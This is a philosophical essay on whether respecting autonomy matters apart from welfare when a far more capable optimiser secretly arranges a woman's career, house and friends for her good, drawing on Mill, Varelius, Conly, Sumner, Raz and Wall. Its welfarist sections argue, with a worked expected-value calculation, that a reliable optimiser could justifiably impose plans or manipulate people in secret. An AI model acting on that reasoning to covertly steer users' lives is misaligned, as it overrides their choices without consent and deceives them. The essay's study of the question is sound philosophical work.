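# Whether respecting people's autonomy matters apart from their welfare when an optimiser chooses outcomes for them

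## What the question asks

In moral philosophy, autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and choices. Almost no philosophers deny that it matters, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, but they disagree about why. They disagree partly about whether autonomy matters apart from welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. People can usually leave this question unanswered, but they need an answer if some agent could arrange their lives to go at least as well as the lives they would have made for themselves.

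Suppose Ruth might lead one of two lives. In the chosen life, she drops out of nursing college, trains as a land surveyor, buys a damp house near a harbour and makes her friends at a rowing club. In the arranged life, she has the same job, house and friends, but an optimiser picked them. An optimiser is an agent that steers the future towards outcomes it ranks highly, and this one is far more capable than the people it affects. It placed the surveying advertisement where she would see it, found a nicer house for the person bidding against her, and got the rowing club to drop its waiting list in the week she was loneliest. The question is whether the arranged life is worse in any way.

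What the question asks depends on what is held equal between a life the optimiser arranges and one it doesn't. Suppose both lives would feel the same to Ruth, hour by hour. This is easiest to imagine if she never learns about the optimiser; if she knows and resents it, the optimiser has to make up for the resentment with other pleasures. If welfare is only happiness, the arranged life is no worse *for Ruth*, but if welfare includes other things, she may have lost some of them.

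Now suppose instead that the two lives are equal in welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be. If running one's own life is part of welfare, the optimiser has to make up for its absence in the arranged life with something else, such as closer friendships or more interesting surveys, so the two lives no longer have exactly the same contents. Since Ruth is by stipulation no worse off in the arranged life, anyone who still objects to it must have a reason other than her welfare.

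A question about lives that go "at least as well" is about equal welfare, but most readers will picture equal happiness. Their unease may show only that there is more to welfare than happiness. One could also reject the equal-welfare comparison outright. If no amount of friendship or good work could make up for having someone else run one's life, then no arranged life goes as well as the chosen one. That is a strong claim about welfare and needs its own defence.

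### What Ruth has lost, if anything

Ruth may have autonomy in some senses of the word and lack it in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four meanings that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, an ideal of character, and a set of rights over oneself. The ideal of character has little bearing on optimisers, but the other three are relevant. In the arranged life Ruth may keep the capacity in full, since she can still reflect, weigh options and change her mind. But she has not exercised it over her job, or not in a way that affected which job she got. Whether the optimiser has violated a right of hers depends on whether she has one, and that may not depend on how well she chooses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who speak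 of autonomy as a right often ground it in a person's potential for self-government or in human dignity, not in how well the person has developed the capacity.

She may not have lost any freedom in the everyday sense either, if that means the absence of constraints on what she chooses and does. The optimiser did not forbid her to do anything or physically stop her.

Agency requires less than autonomy. A person has agency over some matter when what happens depends on her own decisions, whether or not the values behind those decisions are her own. The usual example is a smoker who lights up whenever she decides to but wishes she had no desire to smoke. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built the best-known account of autonomy on cases like this. On their view, a desire is a person's own when, on reflection, she wants to have it. The smoker doesn't want to have her desire to smoke, so she has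 agency over her smoking but not autonomy.

The main difficulty for this account is that upbringing, advertising or a manipulator might have produced the endorsement, just as they might have produced the desire. Asking for a further endorsement of the endorsement raises the same problem again. For an ordinary person under ordinary influences, the puzzle is which influences undermine autonomy. The problem is worse with an optimiser, which could presumably shape what Ruth endorses about as easily as what she wants.

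An arranged life might also fit Ruth's deepest commitments perfectly while giving her no say in it. The philosopher David Enoch calls this kind of fit "non-alienation" and having a say "sovereignty".

### Why a friend does not raise the problem

Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. Dworkin gives a stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Under his definition, an act is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Someone can lack the chance to consent or object because she doesn't know what is being done to her, and the act is still without her consent.

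The optimiser clearly acts without consent and for Ruth's good, but it is less clear whether it *interferes*. Dworkin admits that this condition is the hardest to define. He gives the case of a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. It is similarly hard to say what liberty the optimiser takes from Ruth by moving an advertisement. A strict reading of "interference" could therefore imply that the optimiser is not paternalistic at all, even though it settled the course of Ruth's life. That is a reason to count bypassing a choice as well as overriding one.

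By contrast, a friend who wants Ruth to find good work might tell her that a surveying firm is hiring and read over her application. Ruth can still ignore the tip, botch the interview or quit after a month, and her life will go differently if she does. The friend may also be wrong about what suits her. With pushy friends, bad advice and being managed usually occur together, so people who dislike such friends don't have to work out which one bothers them.

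The optimiser lets us consider autonomy separately from welfare, because we stipulate that it is good at judging what will go well. It foresees that Ruth will ignore the first advertisement, so it prepares a second. It foresees that she would quit under a dull manager, so it finds her a better one. She ends up a contented surveyor whatever she was going to decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, describes this difference in terms of slack. He uses "optimise" to mean narrowing the future to outcomes that rank high in one's preferences. Human helpers cannot narrow it very far, so the person they help still has room to shape it too. The closest human parallel to care from a much more capable agent is parents' care for their children, and even parents cannot predict the future or manipulate a child in fine detail. Yudkowsky worries about help that "optimizes away the links between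 the desirable outcome and your own choices", and he works through the example of an AI that tops up someone's earnings.

A second essay of his, *Measuring Optimization Power*, makes the idea of tightness more exact. It ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and counts how many rank at least as high as the one the agent got. The smaller that number is as a share of the total, the more powerful the optimisation. With invented figures, the friend might get Ruth into the best fifth of the jobs open to her, which leaves thousands of possible jobs and plenty for Ruth to decide. If the optimiser gets her into the best one in ten thousand by its own ranking, it must have left almost no way for her choices to change the result.

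### What makes a life go well

Some things, such as money, have only instrumental value, meaning they are valuable because of what they lead to. Other things have final value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake. A theory of welfare says what has final value *for* a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates this from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer, for example, is a good thing about the painting without being good for it.

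Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups, and each leads to a different assessment of Ruth's case. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, the optimiser's role in Ruth's life affects her welfare only through how she feels, so two lives with equal happiness have equal welfare. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give someone the experience of a wonderful life that they weren't actually living. Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants, so it matters whether Ruth wants to run her own life or only wants the job, the house and the friends. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not only because she enjoys or wants them. Some of these theorists include autonomy on the list.

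Desire theories restrict an optimiser more than they might seem to. People sometimes want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, trained as a monk since early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery because he has no conception of either. His life might well have gone better outside. Many desire theorists respond by appealing to what a person would want if she were fully informed. On the encyclopedia's account, however, a desire theorist must also require that the person actually have the desire. If an optimiser moved the monk to the garden while he still did not want to go, it would satisfy no desire of his and so do him no good. It would first have to get him to want the move, which leads back to the worry about where his wants come from.

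Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of those in it. It leaves open what welfare is, and a welfarist can value autonomy highly, either as a means to welfare or as a part of it. But if the life Ruth chose and the life arranged for her are equal in welfare, and nobody else's welfare differs, a welfarist cannot rank the chosen life higher.

### Judging outcomes and judging acts

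Ranking outcomes is different from saying what anyone may do. Consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, connects the two by holding that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, and not on the act's intrinsic nature or on anything that happened before it. This definition leaves open which consequences are better. The encyclopedia's entry *Consequentializing* therefore treats the ranking as a separate part of the theory, so different rankings produce different versions of consequentialism.

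Autonomy could affect how outcomes are ranked, even though both of Ruth's lives end with the same surveyor in the same damp house, because an outcome can include more than the end state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* counts everything an action brings about, including the action itself, among its consequences. The ranking then compares whole histories, and one in which Ruth found her own way to the harbour may rank higher than one in which the optimiser led her there.

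Work on final value, the value something has for its own sake, supports this. Philosophers long assumed that a thing's final value must come from its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, report that Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill have all rejected this assumption. If they are right, two careers could match in every internal detail and still differ in final value because of how each came about. We then couldn't conclude that Ruth's careers have equal final value just because they match internally, though this doesn't show that they differ.

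Autonomy could also limit what others may do, however the outcomes rank. According to *Consequentialism* (2020), no act is ruled out in principle if right action is only a matter of promoting the good. Deontologists disagree, because they hold that some acts are right or wrong in themselves. A deontologist could grant that the arranged life is better in every respect and still say that the optimiser had no right to arrange it. Knowing what is good for Ruth does not settle who gets to decide, since a person could consistently hold that experts know far better than Ruth what makes her life go well and that nobody may interfere with her for her own good.

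The two ways of counting autonomy support opposite choices in some cases. Suppose Ruth, sober and well informed, wants to take a drug that will destroy her ability to think for herself. If autonomy is a good that counts in the ranking of outcomes, stopping her may well produce more of it, since she loses one decision and keeps all the later ones. If autonomy is a limit on how others may treat her, the optimiser has to let her take the drug, even though this will leave her with less autonomy.

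### Four answers

Four answers to the question have had serious defenders.

- Autonomy matters only as a means: people who run their own lives tend to have better ones.
- Autonomy is part of welfare, so a life that someone else has run is to that extent worse for the person living it.
- Autonomy is a good separate from welfare, and an outcome in which people govern their own lives is better for it even if nobody's life goes better.
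- Autonomy is a right to decide, and an optimiser that takes people's decisions from them wrongs them even when the results are excellent.

With everything else equal, they give these verdicts on Ruth's arranged life:

| Answer | Happiness equal | Welfare equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means to welfare | No loss if welfare is happiness; otherwise she may lack some other good that choosing would have brought | No loss |
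| Part of welfare | Worse for Ruth | No net loss to Ruth; other goods fill the gap |
| Separate good | A worse outcome, even if no worse for Ruth | Still a worse outcome |
| Right to decide | The optimiser has wronged her | The optimiser has still wronged her |

The means answer rules out the other three, because on that answer autonomy matters only for its effects. The other three are compatible, so someone might think that the optimiser has left Ruth worse off, made the world worse and wronged her.

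## Autonomy as a means to welfare

If autonomy matters only as a means to welfare, Ruth loses nothing if her arranged life goes as well as the chosen one, and she gains if it goes better. It doesn't follow that optimisers should arrange people's lives. In *On Liberty* (1859), the utilitarian John Stuart Mill made the most famous case for leaving adults alone, and most of it concerns what happens to people when others run their lives.

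### Mill's case for leaving people alone

Mill allows society to compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good does not justify compelling him, though it is a reason to argue or plead with him. Mill bases this on utility, by which he means people's permanent interests as beings who can develop, rather than on any abstract right. So he has to show that people, including those who choose badly, do better when others leave them alone.

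The argument from self-knowledge, that each person knows more about herself than anyone else does, is easy to overstate. A critic reviewing Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Mill said each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances best, not that people are the best judges of their own interests. Someone can know exactly how much she hates her job and still be bad at finding a better one.

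Mill thought outsiders were usually even worse placed to judge. In his view, the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct is that the public will probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". When a majority sets people's duties to others, it is at least judging its own interests, but when it regulates private conduct, it is guessing at what is good for somebody else or, often, considering only its own tastes. One of his examples is the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power.

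People also differ, so a life that suits one person may cramp another. Mill remarks that a man can't get boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a boot. He meant this as a case for giving people a variety of lives to choose from. But a life made to measure would suit a person just as well, and that is roughly what Ruth's optimiser provides.

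His argument about the faculties is that powers of judgement, like muscles, grow only with use. Someone who picks his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather materials for the decision, make it and stick to it, whereas he needs only the ability to imitate if he lets the world pick for him. This argument doesn't depend on who knows best, since a person may gain from making a choice even when he makes it badly. Ruth's time at nursing college may have taught her to tell a job she admires from a job she wants.

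Other people can learn from her mistakes too. Mill favours different "experiments of living" because people can find out which ways of living are good only by trying them. He admits that few experimenters will improve on established practice. But everyone else can copy those few, so the benefit may be much larger than the losses from all the failed experiments. An adviser who considers only the client's own prospects will ignore this benefit and talk too many people out of doing odd things.

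Mill's case for liberty excludes children and whole societies that he thought unready for it. He accepted that a despot could rule such societies if the despot improved them. The second exclusion is ugly, but it shows that he thought people were entitled to liberty once they could improve through "conviction or persuasion", even if they were less wise than their ruler. Adults can still learn from discussion however far an optimiser surpasses them, so by Mill's test its superiority would not remove their entitlement to liberty.

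### The man guided in some good path

One passage in the third chapter may not be about welfare. Mill concedes that a man who never used his faculties might still be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

A man can live comfortably and not be worth much, so Mill seems to value something other than how well the man's life goes for him. He adds that it would be a considerable loss to replace even the stunted people of his own day with automatons that built the houses, fought the battles and said the prayers. This example proves less than it seems to, because a welfarist would also regret the exchange, since the people had welfare and the automatons presumably have none.

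Mill's chapter title lists individuality among "the elements of well-being", which suggests a different reading. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads him as holding that liberty is part of a person's good. Conly takes him to be arguing from consequences, since he has given up any appeal to abstract right. But Mill also complains that people hardly recognise any intrinsic worth in individual spontaneity, which would be a strange complaint if he valued it only for its results. He gave the best arguments for the view that autonomy matters only as a means to welfare, but he probably didn't fully accept it.

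Unlike the man in the passage, Ruth has not lost her faculties. The optimiser placed the advertisement and dealt with the rival bidder, but she still used every faculty on Mill's list when she compared surveying with nursing, worried about the damp and made up her mind. Mill's worry applies fully to an optimiser that openly takes decisions away, so that people stop bothering to think. It applies much less to one that arranges things without their knowledge and keeps them busy deciding.

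### Would anyone turn down a better chooser?

Varelius (2006), in *The value of autonomy in medical ethics*, concludes that a patient's autonomy has only instrumental value. He disputes a popular argument that because people would refuse to hand over their important choices even to someone they believed would choose better, they must value autonomy for its own sake.

Varelius imagines a woman, A, who badly wants a good marriage and a satisfying career but has found neither. She knows of studies showing that people are much happier with the spouses and jobs that experts pick for them than with the ones they pick themselves. Varelius thinks she would be glad to hand over both decisions. But suppose she refuses, and ends up twice divorced, sick of her work, depressed and drinking. When a friend asks whether she sees anything of value in her life, she replies that at least she brought about the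 disaster herself. He thinks nobody could take this as anything but a bitter joke, although it would be a serious answer if autonomy had value apart from welfare.

The joke is a good argument against the view that autonomy matters more than anything else, but a weaker one against the view that it matters somewhat. Something can have value even if it may be no comfort to a person who has lost much more. Varelius anticipates this reply and answers that his opponents claim people wouldn't give up their important choices even if others could choose better, which requires autonomy to outweigh a great deal of welfare. That is a fair answer to those opponents, but not to someone who gives autonomy a modest weight, since they don't make that claim.

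He also argues that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own doing. Nobody thinks it is a good thing about a terrible crime that the criminal committed it autonomously. This is plausible but awkward for him, because if making a choice ourselves can make a bad outcome worse, perhaps it can also make a good outcome better. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to attribute the extra badness to effects such as guilt.

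In another of Varelius's cases the gain is small. B already likes her fiancé and her job, and the experts could do only slightly better. He thinks that if she turns them down, it may be because she is attached to the fiancé or doubts that the studies apply to her. He says that he too would be unwilling to let others make his important choices, but when he considers why, he thinks about how much they would have to know about him, not about agency or self-creation. This is one philosopher's introspection, and other people may have different reasons.

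Varelius also argues that handing over a choice can itself be an autonomous choice. A patient who consents to surgery does not choose each action the surgeon performs, but he thinks she keeps control in the relevant sense at least while she can withdraw her consent, provided nobody tricked or coerced her into giving it. The optimiser never made Ruth an offer, as the experts do to A and B, so even if he is right about delegation, his argument doesn't cover the arranged life. A defender of the optimiser has to rely on Varelius's other claim, that losing autonomy matters only if it makes her life go worse.

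### What control does for people

How much welfare people get from control is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran in 1973 at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned one treatment to each. The home's administrator then gave a talk on each floor, stressing the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility on the second.

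Residents said how happy they were in general on a scale that, as the World Database of Happiness records it, ran up to 8. The database's entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the averages from one week before the talks and three weeks after them:

| Floor | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth (residents responsible) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
| Second (staff responsible) | 5.99 | 5.84 | −0.15 |

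The two changes differ by about half a point, which is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But only 45 people responded, and the non-response rate was 51 per cent. Each treatment was also given to only one floor, so anything else that changed on one floor that month, such as the arrival of a popular nurse, would look like an effect of the talk.

Eighteen months later, the researchers reported that the benefits had lasted, based on nurses' ratings, health and deaths. They later corrected their statistics on deaths, and the corrected difference between the groups did not meet the usual standard of statistical significance. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* cites other research, by Schulz, showing that choice and some control improve residents' physical and psychological well-being.

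Outside nursing homes, much of the evidence comes from self-determination theory, a school of psychology that treats autonomy as a basic need. Its researchers have often found that people who report more autonomy also report higher well-being. Many of these findings are correlations, which may arise because contented people feel freer.

This research is a reason not to run people's lives openly, but it shows little about a hidden optimiser. Langer and Rodin varied what the administrator told the residents, and self-determination theorists usually ask people whether their actions feel like their own. Ruth would say that hers do. If people benefit from *feeling* in control, she gets that benefit in the arranged life too.

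### Conly's defence of coercion

Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, accepts that people want to run their own lives but thinks that this often does them more harm than good. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit how much debt people can run up. She intends these laws to help people reach their own goals.

Her argument starts with a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If she warns him and he doesn't believe her, she will grab his arm. She thinks many everyday situations are essentially the same, because people do themselves grave harm through an error in thinking. She says smokers typically wish they had never started. Yet about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she was writing, despite public education and high prices.

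The obvious reply is that the man doesn't know what is in the glass, whereas smokers know what is in a cigarette. Conly doubts that there is a clear line between the two. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets "sort of know" the risk but don't vividly imagine life after a serious injury. She thinks every attempt to mark off a small area of permissible paternalism fails in a similar way, so she uses a cost–benefit test instead. Interference is justified when it gives people more than it takes from them, and the costs include how they feel about the interference.

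She also replies to Mill that people conform even when no one forces them to, and stay in ruts that make them miserable, so leaving them alone won't reliably produce either individuality or happiness. She doesn't expect guidance to make people childish, because she follows Aristotle in thinking that they get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance. This is plausible for a law that bans cigarettes and leaves most other decisions to them, but less plausible for an optimiser that handles everything.

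The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that many of her examples assume people put their health first. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse life-saving transfusions, some pregnant women risk death for the chance of a healthy baby, and Justice Jackson ignored warnings that he would die sooner if he kept working. These people need not be mistaken about how to achieve their ends. Competent patients have an absolute right to refuse treatment, and the critic doubts that a consequentialist can justify it. A consequentialist could answer that doctors with the power to overrule patients would too often confuse health with welfare, but this defence depends on doctors making that mistake.

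An optimiser might also remove a safeguard in Conly's own argument. She doesn't think people's irrationality justifies autocracy, because bad reasoning is a general human failing and so gives no group a claim to rule the others. She wants an elected government to pass the laws she proposes. But an optimiser might not share the failing. It could then use her case for interfering with people, and her objection to autocrats wouldn't apply to it.

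### One chance in nine

A welfarist has to weigh what people get from choosing against what they lose by choosing badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth would pick a job worth 7 units of welfare and get 1 more unit from doing the choosing, which makes 8. The optimiser's plan is worth 9 if it has understood what is good for her and 0 if it hasn't. If the risk of that mistake is *p*, imposing the plan is worth 9(1 − *p*) on average. It beats her own choice when

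9(1 − *p*) > 8, that is, when *p* < 1/9.

At a 5 per cent risk the plan is worth 8.55, so the optimiser should impose it. If the risk is 20 per cent, the plan is worth only 7.2 and the optimiser should leave her alone. The one unit she gets from choosing halves the risk at which the optimiser should stop imposing the plan, from two in nine to one in nine.

The risk must include the chance that the optimiser is wrong about its own reliability. Suppose it estimates that it makes this mistake 2 times in 100, but there is also a 1 in 10 chance that it has misunderstood human welfare altogether, so that everything it arranges is worth 0. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, slightly more than one in nine, so it should not impose the plan. It would also make the same mistake with everyone, not only Ruth, whereas people who choose for themselves go wrong in different directions and can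 learn from each other. Mill says that under liberty there are as many possible "independent centres of improvement" as there are individuals.

Imposing a plan also has to do better than offering it. If the optimiser describes a reliable plan to Ruth and she accepts, she gets 9 from the job and 1 from choosing it, for a total of 10. If she declines, she gets her usual 8. If there is no risk of a mistake, imposing the plan gives her 9, so offering it does better on average as long as she is more likely than not to accept.

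### What remains as the optimiser improves

If the risk of a mistake falls to zero, imposing is worth 9, and Ruth's own unaided choice is worth more only if she gets more than 2 units from the act of choosing.

If an optimiser is perfect, a person's self-knowledge is no longer a reason to let her choose for herself. Bioethicists often defend informed consent partly on this ground. According to *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics*, what is good for a person depends partly on her own values, so she tends to be well placed to judge it, though not always. Her values would still help to determine what is good for her, but she would no longer know more about it than anyone else. When staff ask a nursing-home resident what she wants for lunch, they are partly trying to find out what she would enjoy. An optimiser that already knew would not need to ask. Mill's worry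 about bigots also no longer applies if the optimiser is aiming at the person's good and not at its own tastes.

An optimiser that cannot tell how a way of life would turn out before anyone has tried it has a reason to want experiments in living. But it does not necessarily have a reason to let people choose which ways of life to try, because it could assign the experiments itself.

Other benefits of choosing don't depend on the optimiser's ignorance. People develop their judgement by using it, and they may enjoy deciding. As *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents* notes, others also esteem and recognise them for being autonomous. Force can also do harm of its own. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* treats autonomy as instrumentally valuable, yet holds that forcing an intervention on a competent adult does enough psychological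 damage to outweigh even saving the person's life. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Conly's anti-freeze drinker would presumably get over being stopped, but a welfarist still has to count whatever psychological damage force does.

Even so, these benefits don't give anyone a firm claim to make their own choices. The optimiser could set people difficult problems for practice, as a teacher does, and it wouldn't need force if it worked in secret. A perfect welfarist optimiser would let Ruth decide when deciding did her enough good, but not otherwise.

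### Why the arranged life still seems wrong

Some people will accept all this and still feel that something is wrong with the arranged life. A welfarist can explain the feeling without agreeing with it. Everyone who has offered to run other people's lives for their own good has been fallible, and some have been lying. Mill thought that hardly anything except lack of power stops people from imposing their opinions on others. So people do well to resist such offers automatically, which is safer than working out the odds each time, because the person making the offer often provides the estimates. On this explanation, the habit is sound, wherever it came from, but people carry it over to an imaginary case that it doesn't fit. Varelius's B behaves like this when she has read the studies and still doubts that the experts could do better for her.

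The reply is that the thought experiment rules out mistakes, and people still feel the objection. If they objected only because they feared mistakes, their objection should fade as the risk falls from one in nine to one in a million, and disappear at zero.

But a habit of resisting would-be rulers would be useless if people dropped it whenever someone promised them perfect reliability, since bad rulers make that promise too. We should therefore expect the habit to persist even when the example rules out mistakes, so its persistence is only weak evidence that autonomy matters for its own sake. The welfarist's explanation is not evidence against that view either. Parents have good practical reasons to teach their children not to lie, but lying may still be wrong apart from those reasons.

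Removing the danger completely would be a better test than asking people to believe that it is zero. Suppose Ruth learns at ninety that an optimiser chose the course of her life. Her life has gone very well, and the optimiser has shut down for good, so she has no plan left to resist and no doubt about how it turned out. If she still minds, she isn't minding a risk. A welfarist can attribute her reaction to a lifetime's habit. But perhaps she had always wanted to find her own way through life. If so, she never got something she wanted, and on a desire theory her life went less well than she had thought.

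## Autonomy as a part of welfare

On a desire theory, the arranged life was worse for Ruth in some way only if she had wanted to run her own. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that governing your own life is good for you in itself, whatever else comes of it. Enoch (2020) defends this claim in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, and suggests that anyone who doubts it consider the alternatives, such as someone who stumbles onto a career or someone who lives in the only place that was ever an option for him. Their lives may contain a great deal of value, but Enoch thinks they lack the good of self-government.

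That good has to be the exercise of autonomy, since Ruth still has the capacity. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) doubts that the capacity alone makes anyone better off. He describes Randy, who has every power of judgement he needs and spends his days playing video games. Knutzen thinks we owe Randy respect for those powers but can't see how having them makes his life go better. But he thinks a world that funnelled people into good lives would lose something enormous, because they would no longer play an active part in getting there. Other goods would suffer too. A man forced up a mountain may climb with great skill, but the climb is less of an achievement. So the optimiser may have deprived Ruth of some of the value of her career as well as the value of choosing it.

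### Happiness that is one's own

Wayne Sumner stays closest to the idea that welfare is happiness. On his theory, welfare is *authentic* happiness: a person is well off when she is satisfied with her life, provided that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) sets out and criticises this theory.

Sumner adds the first condition because of cases like the deceived businessman, who dies believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact his wife was cheating on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. Sumner counts a person as well informed when learning more would not change how she rates her life. If the businessman would still have rated his life as great after learning the truth, then on Sumner's view it was great.

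Ruth's happiness also depends partly on a false belief, since she thinks nobody was managing her career. On Sumner's theory, her reaction at ninety decides whether her life went well. Two women could lead the same arranged life and differ in welfare because one wouldn't mind learning of the arrangement and the other would be devastated. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism, and this case looks like an example.

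The second condition concerns people such as the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife", who say they are satisfied because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. Sumner objects that they never had the chance to form their own values. Ruth may meet this condition, because her optimiser moved an advertisement and dealt with a rival bidder but, as far as we know, did not change her values.

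Petersen points out that Sumner never says exactly what autonomy is. He also gives a good counterexample to the information condition. A man points a toy gun at you, which you believe is real, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror rested on a false belief, so on Sumner's theory it did not lower your welfare, which is hard to accept. If terror based on a false belief is still bad for you, contentment based on one may still be good for you, and Ruth's happiness could add to her welfare even if she would be devastated to learn the truth.

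### Raz and Wall on options

On Sumner's theory, happiness counts towards welfare only if it is autonomous. Joseph Raz treats autonomy as a good in its own right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, and holds that autonomy is a constituent of well-being in modern societies. People in these societies are expected to choose their own careers and spouses, so someone who can't choose will do badly. In a differently organised society, people might flourish without much autonomy. A powerful optimiser could change the society as well as Ruth's place in it. If it brought back inherited trades and arranged marriages, and ran them well, her grandchildren might need autonomy less than she did.

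Raz also thinks autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. A man who spends his days counting pebbles on a beach gains nothing from having chosen to. Raz concludes that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options, which suggests that an optimiser could remove all the bad ones without any loss.

In *Autonomy and Options*, Steven Wall mostly accepts the link between autonomy and the good, with two reservations. Turning down a worthless option can make a person more autonomous, so removing it may be a small loss to her. People can also pursue good things in bad ways. In Bernard Williams's version of Gauguin's life, the painter abandons his family to work in Polynesia. Wall thinks this was wrong, but that having and taking the option could still have made Gauguin's life better for him.

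Wall puts autonomy on an objective list of goods. On his account, autonomy extends over long stretches of a life, so one free choice at the start is not enough. A woman who freely enters a marriage that ends her say over everything afterwards has chosen her life autonomously, but she no longer lives autonomously. The same is true of someone who freely hands her whole life to an optimiser.

A person also needs options to live autonomously. Wall borrows Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to live on. Nobody pushed him or is interfering with him, but he has only trivial things to decide and can't lead his life on his own terms. Wall then considers someone who happens to lead exactly the life she would have chosen but has no control over whether she gets it. In a further case, closer to Ruth's, you weigh what seem to be several options and choose the only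 one you actually had. Wall thinks that if you found this out, you would judge your choice to have lacked something significant. Autonomy depends partly on what would have happened if you had decided differently, and the optimiser had a second advertisement ready in case Ruth ignored the first.

More options are not always better. Some tempt people away from their own plans, as the Sirens' song would have done to Ulysses. Wall judges a set of options partly by how worthwhile they really are and partly by how well they fit the person's outlook and history. A man who has built his life around the family farm loses autonomy when the market drives it out of business, even if a dozen other jobs are open to him. The best set therefore differs from person to person and changes as people age. Wall says that someone who knew all the facts, including what would have happened otherwise, could perhaps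 work out which set is best. A sufficiently capable optimiser could come close, so on his account it could try to give Ruth a good set of options instead of choosing her career for her.

It may also matter who takes an option away. Wall thinks unjust interference by a stranger is hardly worse for our options than a natural obstacle, while interference by an employer or a spouse is much worse because it damages a relationship that shapes our lives. Ruth's optimiser is hard to classify on this view, because it is more involved in her life than any spouse but she has no relationship with it to damage.

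### The experience machine

The views of Sumner, Raz and Wall all require welfare to depend on more than how a life feels. Philosophers usually defend this with Nozick's experience machine. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine gives you a lifetime of experiences you choose, and you forget having plugged in. Friendly aliens run the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so you needn't stay behind to look after anyone. If welfare depends only on how a life feels, you should plug in, but most people say they wouldn't.

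Nozick's stipulations are meant to isolate the question of whether anything besides how a life feels makes it better for the person living it. They don't isolate autonomy, because someone in the machine loses real friends, real achievements and contact with the world along with control over her life. Ruth, by contrast, has a real job and real friends at her rowing club. Even if everyone refused the machine, it wouldn't follow that they would object to Ruth's arranged life.

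People's reasons for refusing Nozick's experience machine may not be good evidence about welfare either. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had ignored some stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In another study, Guido Löhr found failures of imagination among 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

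People may also just prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the scenario. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. When the life outside was worse, 3 of 24 students chose to leave, which shows only that most people won't accept a bad life for the sake of a real one. In a neutral version, 59 per cent stayed in the machine. Basil Smith found that 71 per cent stayed in a similar test with a more varied group, but he also objected that leaving meant losing everyone you knew, which is a good reason to stay.

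Weijers tried to remove these distortions by asking whether a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine should connect to it for good, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with an experience pill, which leaves people's perception of the world intact. The pill was accepted by 53 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the machine.

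| Experiment | Scenario | Chose reality or refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, worse life outside | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, neutral life outside | 41% |
| Weijers | Stranger, half his life already in the machine | 45% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | 47% |

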